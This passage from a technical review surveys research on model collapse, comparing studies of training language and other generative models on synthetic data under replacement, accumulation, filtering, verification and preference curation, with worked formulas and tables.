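Developers who use synthetic data usually combine it with other data. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, varied the synthetic share of the training data from 0% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. The tasks were maths problems, programming, factual questions, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. A model fine-tuned on the original examples wrote the synthetic ones, and nobody checked its answers.

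Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the training data was synthetic. Above 30%, it fell by 8% to 15%, even in the larger models. Performance fell most on maths tasks and least on common-sense tasks. That may be because a maths answer is either right or wrong, and a fairly weak model's unchecked solutions will include many wrong ones.

These thresholds are a rough guide at best. The paper is a preprint that lists no institutional affiliations, and it mistakenly describes the Shumailov team's study as being about image generation. Most runs used the 6.9-billion-parameter model for a single round. The claim that the 12-billion-parameter model tolerates about twice as much synthetic data as the smallest one is based on a few conditions, mainly in maths.

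Du and colleagues say that calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) worsens two or three generations before accuracy does. Their study ran no chain for more than three generations, so it could hardly have shown such a long lead.

### Several models in one loop

Training data from the public web is likely to include text from many models besides a model's own predecessor. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether having more models slows the damage. They divided about 800,000 tokens from wikitext2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m. In each round, they pooled all the models' output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the models again. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2.

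A single model did best at the start, since it trained on all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Over ten rounds, the groups of four had the lowest average perplexity for both kinds of model. The groups of 16 started badly and improved with time, and when Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept increasing. Using a model with 350 million parameters made collapse worse in the small groups and increased the advantage of the larger ones. That advantage persisted when Hodel and West included 10% real text in every round.

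Hodel and West attribute this to diversity, on the theory that models that differ can correct one another's errors. However, they measure diversity only by the number of models. All the models began as identical copies, and from the second round on they trained on random portions of the same pool, so they may not have differed much.

Another possible explanation is slower training. In a group of 16, each model trains on only a sixteenth of the text, so each round changes it less, which could look a lot like resistance to bad data. An experiment that gave every model the same amount of text, whatever the size of its group, would help to distinguish slower training from resistance.

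Models can also pass on useful knowledge. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, consider several developers who each have some private data, share some public data, and later collect published text generated by all their models. If one developer's private data covers a subject that another's lacks, some of its content reaches the other developer through the published text. Vu and colleagues find, using a mathematical model and experiments on language models, that this exchange can introduce models to new concepts but can also make them perform more alike on shared tasks.

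When models share a pool of training data, a weak model can also damage the data for the others. In one of Liu and Han's experiments, three models contributed equally to a shared pool. When random draws were reused across texts, two of the models became repetitive and shifted the whole pool away from its starting point. All three stayed varied when each text had its own draws.

### The scale of the experiments

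| Study | Models | Human text | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m | Wikipedia | About 10 |
| Hodel and West | OPT and GPT-2, 124 to 355 million parameters | Wikipedia | 10, with one test of 20 |
| Liu and Han | Eight models, 1 to 4 billion | Wikipedia | Mostly 3, at most 8 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Biographies | 5 |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B | A mixed collection, the Pile | 10 |
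| Du and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion | Training sets for five tasks | 1 to 3 |

None of the chains that ran for ten generations used a model with more than about 7 billion parameters. Hodel and West estimate that leading models have trillions of parameters and train on about a million times as much text as wikitext2 contains.

All six teams also fine-tuned models already pretrained, mostly on human text. The pretrained weights may hide some of the damage, as in Le's test with OPT-125m. The Shumailov team decided against training from scratch because of the energy it would use. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did train from scratch, but they used very small models and children's stories.

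Restarting each round from earlier weights may hide some of the degradation, but how much is uncertain. In the biography experiment, the MMLU score fell to 32% when each round continued from the previous round's model, but only to 39% with restarts. Liu and Han made a similar comparison with StableLM-2-1.6B and found no difference after three generations.

Most of the chains also started from a single source, often Wikipedia. If a fact drops out of such a chain, no other text in the chain can restore it. A developer who collects new data from the web might find the same fact on another page, written by a person or by a model that could still produce it.

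## How keeping or adding human data changes the result

The outcome of a chain depends heavily on whether developers keep the original human data. Some experiments replace the data, so each generation trains only on the previous model's output. Others accumulate it, so each generation trains on the original human data plus all the synthetic data made since. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider accumulation more realistic because training sets have grown. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

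### The experiment with children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two regimes on TinyStories, the collection of children's stories mentioned earlier, which has about 470 million tokens. They trained each model from scratch, in one pass through the data, and had it write a new collection of the same size. The new stories then either replaced the old training set or were added to it. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on stories kept out of training.

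| Model | Sampling temperature | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 design, 9 million | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 design, 12 million | 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 design, 42 million | 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 design, 125 million | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

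Loss rose under replacement in every case and fell slightly under accumulation. Replacement did by far the most harm at a temperature of 0.3. By the tenth generation, the model trained at that setting had a loss of 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with a perplexity of 6 for the first model. The largest model's stories contained non-words such as "possibilitant" by the eighth generation under replacement.

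The size of the training set explains only part of the difference. In another version, the researchers discarded the old stories but had each model write a larger new set, so that the training set grew as much as in the accumulate regime. The smallest model's loss reached 2.18 by the fourth generation, which is better than 2.39 but much worse than the 1.74 it reached when the original stories were kept.

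The slight improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training. Each model made one pass through its training set, and the accumulated set kept growing, so later models trained for more steps. When the researchers used only a fifth of the stories, the extra steps from making three passes instead of one lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

The accumulating chains were also short. The paper's table of losses stops at their fourth generation, while some replacement chains ran for ten. Marchi and colleagues' proof, described earlier, implies that a loop with a temperature of 0.3 should eventually degenerate even if it keeps all its data, so a loss of 1.75 after four generations may not last. The experiment is also a poor test of whether accumulation protects rare human content, because its "real" data, TinyStories, is simple text written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

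Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules. Its error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when synthetic data was added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the error rose, almost entirely in the first generation trained on synthetic data.

The exception was the experiment on faces from the first section, where error still rose slowly under accumulation and glasses became rare in the generated faces. Under replacement, the models ended up producing a single face. These models were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. When the researchers gave the model trained on accumulated data a real photograph of someone in glasses, it could still rebuild the glasses, so it could still represent them even though it rarely generated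 them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention contrary evidence from Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues (2023), who saw a different kind of model deteriorate quickly on a much smaller dataset even though its data accumulated. This deterioration seems to have happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the existing collection contained.

### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression is simple enough that the effect of keeping the original data can be calculated exactly. Each example consists of $d$ input numbers and one output, a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the true weights.

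Under replacement, each generation adds an equal amount of independent noise to the weights, so after $n$ generations the error is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

Under accumulation, the weights $\hat w_{n+1}$ are the average of what one would get by fitting each of the $n+1$ batches separately. The newest batch comes from the current model, so fitting it returns the current weights plus some new noise $e_{n+1}$. The average therefore moves only a little:

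$$\hat w_{n+1}=\frac{n\hat w_n+(\hat w_n+e_{n+1})}{n+1}=\hat w_n+\frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

Since the error is a square, the noise from generation $i$ contributes in proportion to $1/i^2$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

If generation $i$ instead trains on a purely synthetic set $i$ times the original size, the terms of the sum are $1/i$, and the sum grows slowly but without limit. The table applies these formulas to a case with a noise variance of 1, 100 inputs and 1,101 examples per batch. The last row uses the same formula for a developer who collects a new batch of real examples each time and keeps them all.

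| Training data | 1 generation | 20 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Ever larger synthetic sets | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Accumulate | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.164 |
| Real data only, all kept | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Under accumulation, the error never exceeds about 0.1645, however long the chain runs. But it never improves on the first model's 0.1 either. In this example, a developer who stopped after one generation would have the best model that the synthetic data could offer. (Here each fit is exact, so later models gain nothing from training for longer, as the story-writing models did.)

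### How a little synthetic data can stop more data from helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study what happens as a training set grows while a fixed share of it remains synthetic. They also use linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Slightly different weights generate the real and synthetic outputs, and $c^2$ measures how much those outputs differ.

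A model that trains on both kinds of example without distinguishing them ends up between the two sets of weights. If a share $p$ of the data is synthetic, its weights are off by about $p$ times the difference, and squaring this gives $p^2c^2$. With many more examples than inputs, the total error is approximately

$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2,$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples. More data reduces the first term but not the second. The table uses the full version of this formula for 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a $c^2$ of 1, the worst quality that Dohmatob and colleagues simulated.

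| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.25 |

According to the paper's summary, even 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse. That is true in the long run, but in this example the 1% makes almost no difference until the training set reaches hundreds of thousands of examples. The formula squares the share of synthetic data, so 10% has a floor 100 times as high as 1%.

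In their proof, Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if its distribution differs from the one used for testing, so systematically biased human data would have the same effect as model-generated data. They also assume that the mismatch stays fixed as the training set grows, which is pessimistic because developers could use better generators later.

Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues partly support the theory. Small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits eventually stopped improving with additional data when some of it was synthetic. The researchers then trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, a set of children's stories similar to TinyStories, mixed with stories from another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data but did not stop it. They expect the improvement to level off eventually, but this is still a prediction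 for language models.

They also find that synthetic data can harm larger models more. In one test, they trained GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers only on synthetic stories. The deeper models did better up to about 10 billion training tokens, but worse beyond about 30 billion. Their theory predicts a similar pattern when the synthetic data is poor. A bigger model reproduces the data's mismatch with real data more closely when it has plenty of examples, but may be less affected when it has more parameters than examples.

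Changing the mixture of real and synthetic data is not an easy fix. If a developer knows which examples are synthetic and gives them less weight, the best weight for them approaches zero as the training set grows. Another method mixes real and synthetic data over repeated rounds, with each new model generating better synthetic data for the next. This restores the normal rate of improvement, but in simulations with half real data and five rounds, it did worse than training on the real half alone. The paper's formula for many rounds implies the opposite. With equal noise in both sources, the error should settle at 4/3 of $\sigma^2d/n$, while the real half alone would give twice $\sigma^2d/n$. Five rounds may have been too few, or the simulation may have reused the same real examples.

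### Bounded error and lost improvement

The two papers make different comparisons, so their results need not conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare later models with the first one to see whether the error grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still helps, and compare a model's performance with what it could have been if all its training data were real.

Both can be right about the same chain. After 20 generations in the regression example, the accumulated data gives an error of 0.16, which is below the limit. The developer now has 20 times as much data as at the start, but the error is about 35 times the 0.005 that the same number of real examples would give.

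The story experiment allows a similar comparison, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not point it out. When the smallest model trained on a fifth of the stories, its loss was 2.56. After four generations of accumulation, the training set was four-fifths the size of the full collection, but three-quarters of it was synthetic, and the loss was 2.28. A single pass through the full collection gave a loss of 1.82. The synthetic stories, or at least the additional training, therefore lowered the loss, but by much less than a similar number of original stories would have.

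This lost improvement may be the more serious problem for a developer that has enough computing power but too little human text. Keeping the old data can stop models from getting worse, but it doesn't provide what the next model needs to improve.

### A steady supply of real data

In the cases so far, the chain's stock of human data was fixed, but developers also collect new human text each year, mixed with model output that they may not recognise. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study this situation using a very simple task, estimating an average.

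In each round, the developer receives a new pool of numbers. A share $s$ of them are real, and the rest come from a source centred on the developer's previous estimate. The developer can't tell them apart and averages everything received so far. If $v$ is the variance of a single round's average, the variance of the estimate after $t$ rounds is

$$V_t=\left(1-\frac{s}{t}\right)^2V_{t-1}+\frac{v}{t^2}.$$

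The first term shows how quickly old mistakes fade, and the second is the new noise, which shrinks as the collection grows. With no new real data, $s$ is zero, so old mistakes never fade and the variance rises to 1.645 times $v$, the same constant as in the regression example. After 1,000 rounds, a mistake from the first round has shrunk to about 4% of its original size if half of each new pool is real, and to 52% if only a tenth is real.

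Once more than half of the new data is real, Amin and colleagues show that the error falls at the usual rate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. Below half, it falls in proportion to $t^{-s}$. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) gives a rate of the same form for generative models. Under its assumptions, the distance between the model and the real distribution after $t$ rounds is at most of order

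$$t^{-\min(p,s)},$$

where $p$ is the rate that the same training method would achieve without contamination. (An extra factor of $\log t$ appears when $p$ and $s$ are equal.) For a method with the usual $p$ of one half, the two papers agree on where the slowdown begins.

Improvement can slow severely when little of the new data is real. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds if at least half of the new data is real, but 32 times as many if a fifth is real and about 1,000 times as many if a tenth is. At these lower shares, the chain still improves in theory, but so slowly that a developer would hardly notice.

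### Why treating all data alike can fail

Amin and colleagues also show that a simple average can be the wrong method. If no new real data arrives, the best estimate in their example uses only the first round, which gives a variance of $v$ instead of 1.645 times $v$. Giving extra weight to the first round also helps when a small share of the new data is real. To do this, a developer needs to know when each example arrived, but not whether it is synthetic.

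The failure is worse in classification. Suppose a model has to learn a cut-off on a line, with every point above it labelled "yes" and every point below it labelled "no". The usual method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Each round adds new points, and the previous model labels a fixed share of them.

If that share is more than half, the method can stop improving before it finds the right cut-off. Between the true cut-off and the model's current one, the previous model's labels are all wrong. Once they outnumber the correct labels there, repeating the old mistake matches more of the labels than correcting it would.

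Amin and colleagues describe two other algorithms whose error does shrink to zero, however much of the data is contaminated. Unlike ordinary loss minimisation, these algorithms can take the earlier models into account. They work for a broad class of classification problems, but the proof doesn't consider how much computation they need, so they can't simply replace the methods developers use to train language models.

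### Whether one real data point is enough

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result for exponential families, a large group of standard probability distributions that includes the bell curve. When each new model trains only on the previous one's output, variety shrinks until a model's samples all share the same key statistics. Adding one data point from outside the loop can prevent this, even if each round uses an enormous number of synthetic examples. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version of the paper in May 2026.

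The proof requires a new real data point in every round of training, not just one in total, although Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described the finding as a way to bypass collapse with a single human-made data point.

One example is a physicist's model of small magnets that each point up or down. In a closed loop, all of them eventually point the same way. When each round used 50 synthetic examples and one outside example, a model with ten magnets stayed varied throughout a simulation of ten million rounds. A prior, which is a built-in preference for certain parameter values, also prevented collapse in some cases. But in another example, which used the Poisson distribution to describe counts such as the number of letters that arrive in a day, the average count fell to zero even with a prior unless outside data was added.

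Preventing collapse does not make the model accurate. If each round includes $m$ real examples and no prior, the long-run distribution of the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model matches the real distribution $q$. The number of synthetic examples doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that the true average is ten letters a day and each round includes one real count. The formula implies that the model's estimate keeps wandering around ten with a standard deviation of about 2.2. That is as accurate as an average of two real days. After 1,000 rounds, the developer would have 1,000 real counts, and their plain average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

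Rare content is more likely to be lost. In the garden diaries from the first section, 5% of the sentences end with "hoopoe". If the word-counting model sees one real sentence per round, the formula implies that the hoopoe's share is below one in a thousand about 55% of the time. With ten real sentences per round, this happens about 2% of the time. Rarer content needs more real data, so to preserve something that occurs once in a billion sentences, a developer would need on the order of a billion real sentences, regardless of how much synthetic text was mixed in.

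This is one reason the result does not carry over directly to language models, which have to preserve a very large number of rare words, facts and phrases. Another, according to Jangjoo and colleagues, is that these networks have so many parameters that they operate under very different conditions from those of the classical statistics behind the proof. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test the idea on larger and more complex models.

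### Which models collapse in a network

When several developers train on one another's output, whether a model collapses also depends on where the others get their data. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these dependencies as a diagram with an arrow from model A to model B if B learns from A's output. A stable source is one that never retrains, such as a supply of human data or a model that nobody updates.

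They count a model as collapsed if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit as the rounds continue. A model collapses only if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source, or if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no such path. Every model that meets either condition collapses.

Training only on synthetic data can therefore be safe. If model A learns only from stable sources and model B learns only from A, neither collapses. But a model can collapse even if most of its data is human. In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from human data and from one of the three. The three drift further and further from the truth, and the fourth drifts with them.

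The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues helps explain this. If a tenth of the data has a fixed mismatch, it adds a fixed error of $0.01c^2$, but here $c^2$ keeps growing, though perhaps slowly. If the closed group behaved like the replacement chain in the regression example, its error would rise by 0.1 per round, and a model that took a tenth of its data from the group would get worse by only about 0.001 per round.

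In another example from Wu and colleagues, several newer models train on the output of an old model, which is stable because nobody updates it. If its developer starts retraining it on the output of one of the newer models, the two form a closed loop. That one new link makes all five models in the network collapse, including one that also trains on human data.

The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models. They assume that each source a developer uses supplies at least some fixed share of its training data, and that training sets grow slowly compared with the number of rounds. Under these assumptions, no model collapses if every developer includes some human data in every round. But a developer who does so can still be at risk from a closed group elsewhere, and can't detect that risk from the share of human data in its own training set.

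## Filtering, checking and selecting synthetic text

Developers who run short of human text can also filter, verify or curate synthetic text. Filtering means trying to detect machine text and then removing it or giving it less weight in training. Verification means keeping only outputs that pass a check from outside the loop, such as a test of whether a program runs. Curation means keeping the outputs that users, raters or an automatic judge rank highest. Filtering can at most recover the human text already in the pool, while verification and curation add new information from the check or from the preferences used to select outputs.

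### Detecting machine text

Drayson and colleagues also tested whether detecting machine-generated text could prevent the damage. They used the sampling methods that had done the most harm in the experiments described earlier, and treated the origin of each training text as unknown. They then trained a detector and used its output to set the probability of drawing each text for the next training set, a form of importance sampling. This prevented collapse in both GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and performance improved when the pool contained enough human text. The test may have been fairly easy, though, because the most harmful sampling methods produce repetitive text, which is presumably easier to detect.

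A detector can help even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 20% of a developer's new text is human-written, and a detector removes 90% of the machine text along with 5% of the human text. About 70% of the remaining text is then human-written. In the averaging task that Amin and colleagues studied, a 70% human share is enough to restore the normal rate of improvement, but a 20% share is not.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a whole collection of text before anyone trains on it, without knowing which models contributed to it. The score combines three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how steeply phrase frequencies fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Earlier detection research found that separate models disagree less about machine text than about human text.

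The researchers put the measurements in a list $f$ and compare it with the averages $\mu$ from human text written before language models were in wide use. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much the measurements vary in the human sample, separately and together. If they varied independently, a text that was 3, 2 and 1 standard deviations from the averages would score $\sqrt{9+4+1}$, or about 3.7.

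The researchers tested the score on unfamiliar generators, using text from four small models and leaving any related model out of the scoring panel. A random machine document scored higher than a random human one between 82% and 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind, and repeated runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. The largest of the four generators has 135 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about text from current models. In a separate test on repetitive text that the researchers wrote by hand, vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the full score.

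A false alarm means throwing away human text. The researchers first set the threshold on the same 15 documents they had used to fit the score, aiming to flag 5% of clean text, but it flagged 21% of the encyclopaedic, legal and clinical documents. When they set it on 100 separate documents, the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six subject areas. However, the "human" documents came from templates in every area except source code.

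The formula also squares each deviation, so text with an unusually rich vocabulary can score as high as text with an unusually poor one. A threshold therefore tends to remove unusual writing of every kind, including the rare human writing that a developer most needs to keep. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter would remove 50,000 of every million human documents, and unusual ones would be overrepresented among them.

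It is still unclear whether removing the flagged text leads to a better model. Myakala and colleagues planted eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70% machine text, removed the highest-scoring parts, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts even when they removed nothing, so filtering could hardly improve recall. When they removed three-quarters of the collection, recall dropped to five or six because they were also removing text that contained the facts.

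Screening is also slow. On one processor core, the three-model panel takes at least 3,674 hours per billion tokens, so a corpus the size of Llama 3's would take about 55 million hours. Using the panel only on borderline text cuts the time by about 62%. Graphics processors should be much faster, but the team had none available.

### Ignoring what the model already predicts

Another approach keeps all the text and changes how the model learns from it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and found that it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its own output than to those in unseen text. They therefore propose ignoring any token that the model already predicts with high confidence. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, their truncated cross-entropy loss is

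$$\mathrm{TCE}(p)=\begin{cases}-\ln p & \text{if } p\le\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{if } p>\gamma,\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\gamma$ of, for example, 0.9.

In the garden diaries, this changes nothing while "robin" has a probability of 70%. If "robin" drifts above 90% over the generations, the robin sentences drop out of the loss, and the remaining sparrow and hoopoe sentences push its probability back down. The threshold therefore limits the model's confidence, even where high confidence is justified. If real text continued a phrase in the same way 99% of the time, this loss would tend to hold the model near 90%.

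The researchers use a bell curve to explain why the method should preserve variety. If a model trains only on samples at least $a$ standard deviations from the mean, the variance is multiplied by

$$\eta(a)=1+\frac{a\,\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the area to its left. Suppose that biased sampling removes a tenth of the variance in each generation. Leaving out the tenth of the samples nearest the mean ($a$ of about 0.126) raises the variance by a factor of 1.11, which cancels the loss. The balance is delicate, though. In the team's simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse substantially, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

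The test on language models had six stages. At each one, the current model regenerated the entire previous training set, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and eventually about 17%. After five rounds of synthetic data based on Wikipedia, models trained with the truncated loss did better overall than those trained with the ordinary loss on tests of grammar, common sense and recall of facts from the training text.

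The paper's main claim is that models can tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before collapsing. This can't be literally true of the six-stage test, because the synthetic share there jumps from zero to 50%, and 2.3 times 50% is more than the whole training set. The figure more likely compares amounts of synthetic data, or the number of rounds before a model's score drops below a chosen level. In the second case, it would depend on the level chosen.

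*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reports on a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study's truncated loss and its figure of 2.3 match *FORTIFAI*, so it appears to be the same work and not independent confirmation. The method changes the training objective instead of classifying documents as human or machine-made, so it has no detection error rate to compare with SynthSentry's.

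The method may work less well on text from the open web. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B was no more confident about the generated text than about unseen text. High confidence therefore seems to indicate a model's own output rather than machine text in general. A developer whose data comes mostly from other companies' models might benefit less.

### Keeping only what passes a check

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what happens when the checker is itself somewhat wrong. They use linear regression, with true weights $\theta^{*}$ that nobody knows. The verifier, which could be a person or a better model, has its own estimate $\theta_c$. It accepts a synthetic example with inputs $x$ and output $y$ if

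$$|y-x^{\top}\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

where $r$ sets how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. It answers only yes or no, and the developer never sees $\theta_c$.

In an unfiltered loop, nothing moves the weights back towards the truth, but a verifier can. The examples it accepts fit its criteria better than the model's raw output does, so training on them moves the next model towards those criteria. This usually helps if the verifier is closer to the truth than the model is.

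The same thing happens when a model estimates a single number. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the first model, which saw very little data, estimates 9. Each model generates unlimited numbers around its estimate, with a standard deviation of 1, and the next model's estimate is the average of the numbers the verifier accepts.

| Verifier | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
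|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (accepts numbers within 1 of 10.5) | 9.00 | 10.11 | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| Lenient (accepts numbers within 2 of 10.5) | 9.00 | 9.51 | 9.79 | 9.97 | 10.19 | 10.42 |

With the strict verifier, the error falls from 1 to 0.11 in one round, even though the verifier is off by 0.5. After that, the model moves away from the truth and settles on the verifier's estimate. With the lenient verifier, the same thing happens more slowly, and the model is closest to the truth after three rounds. Yi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for regression, where the model converges to $\theta_c$, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". Strictness affects only how fast it gets there. A developer would like to stop when the error is lowest, but needs real data to measure the error.

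Yi and colleagues describe the early gain as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model trained on a few real examples has a large random error, and the verifier replaces some of that with a smaller, constant error. A model that is already more accurate than its verifier can become less accurate from the start. In the example, the strict verifier would move an estimate of 10.1 to 10.38 in one round.

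They also trained a variational autoencoder on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became sharper and ended up looking similar to those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Anything the model learned beyond the first 500 images had to come through the verifier. The researchers report that their experiments fine-tuning a small language model to summarise news articles also support the theory.

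The verifier's bias matters less in some subjects than in others. A program that checks arithmetic or runs code against good tests is rarely wrong about whether an answer is correct. Developers can therefore check synthetic examples most reliably in maths, where unchecked ones did the most harm in Du and colleagues' experiments. A language model that grades essays is likely to have systematic preferences, and repeated filtering would pull later models towards them. Even a perfect check for correctness does not protect variety, because a model that always gives the same one of ten valid solutions will pass every time.

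Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small neural network to filter synthetic examples from simple statistical distributions. It weights the examples so that the next estimate moves towards the one obtained from examples that a person or program has labelled as good. According to the paper's summary, the method converges even with a constant sample size, but the proof assumes that the random error in each step shrinks to zero, which normally requires samples that keep growing. The labeller's idea of "good" again determines where the model ends up.

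### Keeping what people prefer

Users already select some of the synthetic material that developers train on. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens if each new model trains on outputs selected in this way.

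In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs, $x_1,\dots,x_K$, and picks $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where the reward $r$ measures how much users like an output. It is convenient to write $w(x)=e^{r(x)}$ and call this the output's preference weight. If one output has a weight of 2 and another has a weight of 1, a user who sees both is twice as likely to pick the first.

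The next model is assumed to learn the distribution of picks exactly. Since an output $x$ could be in any of the $K$ places, its new probability is $K$ times its old probability times its average chance of being picked from such a set. When $K$ is very large, the weights on offer add up to about $K$ times their average, so the chance of being picked is $w(x)/(K\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w])$. The two factors of $K$ cancel, which leaves

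$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by its preference weight, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. After $t$ rounds, the probability is proportional to $p_0(x)\,w(x)^t$.

If two outputs start out equally likely and have weights of 2 and 1, the odds after $t$ rounds are $2^t$ to 1 in favour of the first. Its probability is 0.67 after one round, 0.8 after two and 0.999 after ten.

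The average weight after each round follows directly from the update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[w]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}.$$

In the example, the average preference score rises from 1.5 to 1.67, then to 1.8, and approaches 2. It keeps rising as long as some outputs are preferred to others. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average converges to the highest score available at the start, while the variance of the scores falls to zero. Selection can therefore protect quality, as judged by those choosing the outputs, while destroying variety.

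Outputs that tie for the highest reward all survive in their original proportions, but exact ties are probably rare. If one output's reward is even slightly higher, that output eventually dominates, though this can take many rounds. With weights of 1.01 and 1, the first output's probability is 0.52 after ten rounds, 0.73 after 100 and above 0.9999 after 1,000. Slight preferences should therefore have little effect over a few model generations.

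Adding original data in every round limits the effect. The table gives the probability of the preferred output in the two-output example, where the original data contains both outputs equally often. Every row except the second assumes that users choose from a very large number of candidates.

| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only curated outputs | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
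| Only curated outputs, chosen from four candidates | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.996 |
| One-tenth original data | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Half original data | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Offering only four candidates slows the loss slightly, but mixing in original data stops it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that training on a mixture of original and curated data keeps the model within a fixed distance of the original distribution. But with four candidates, the proof applies only when curated outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data.

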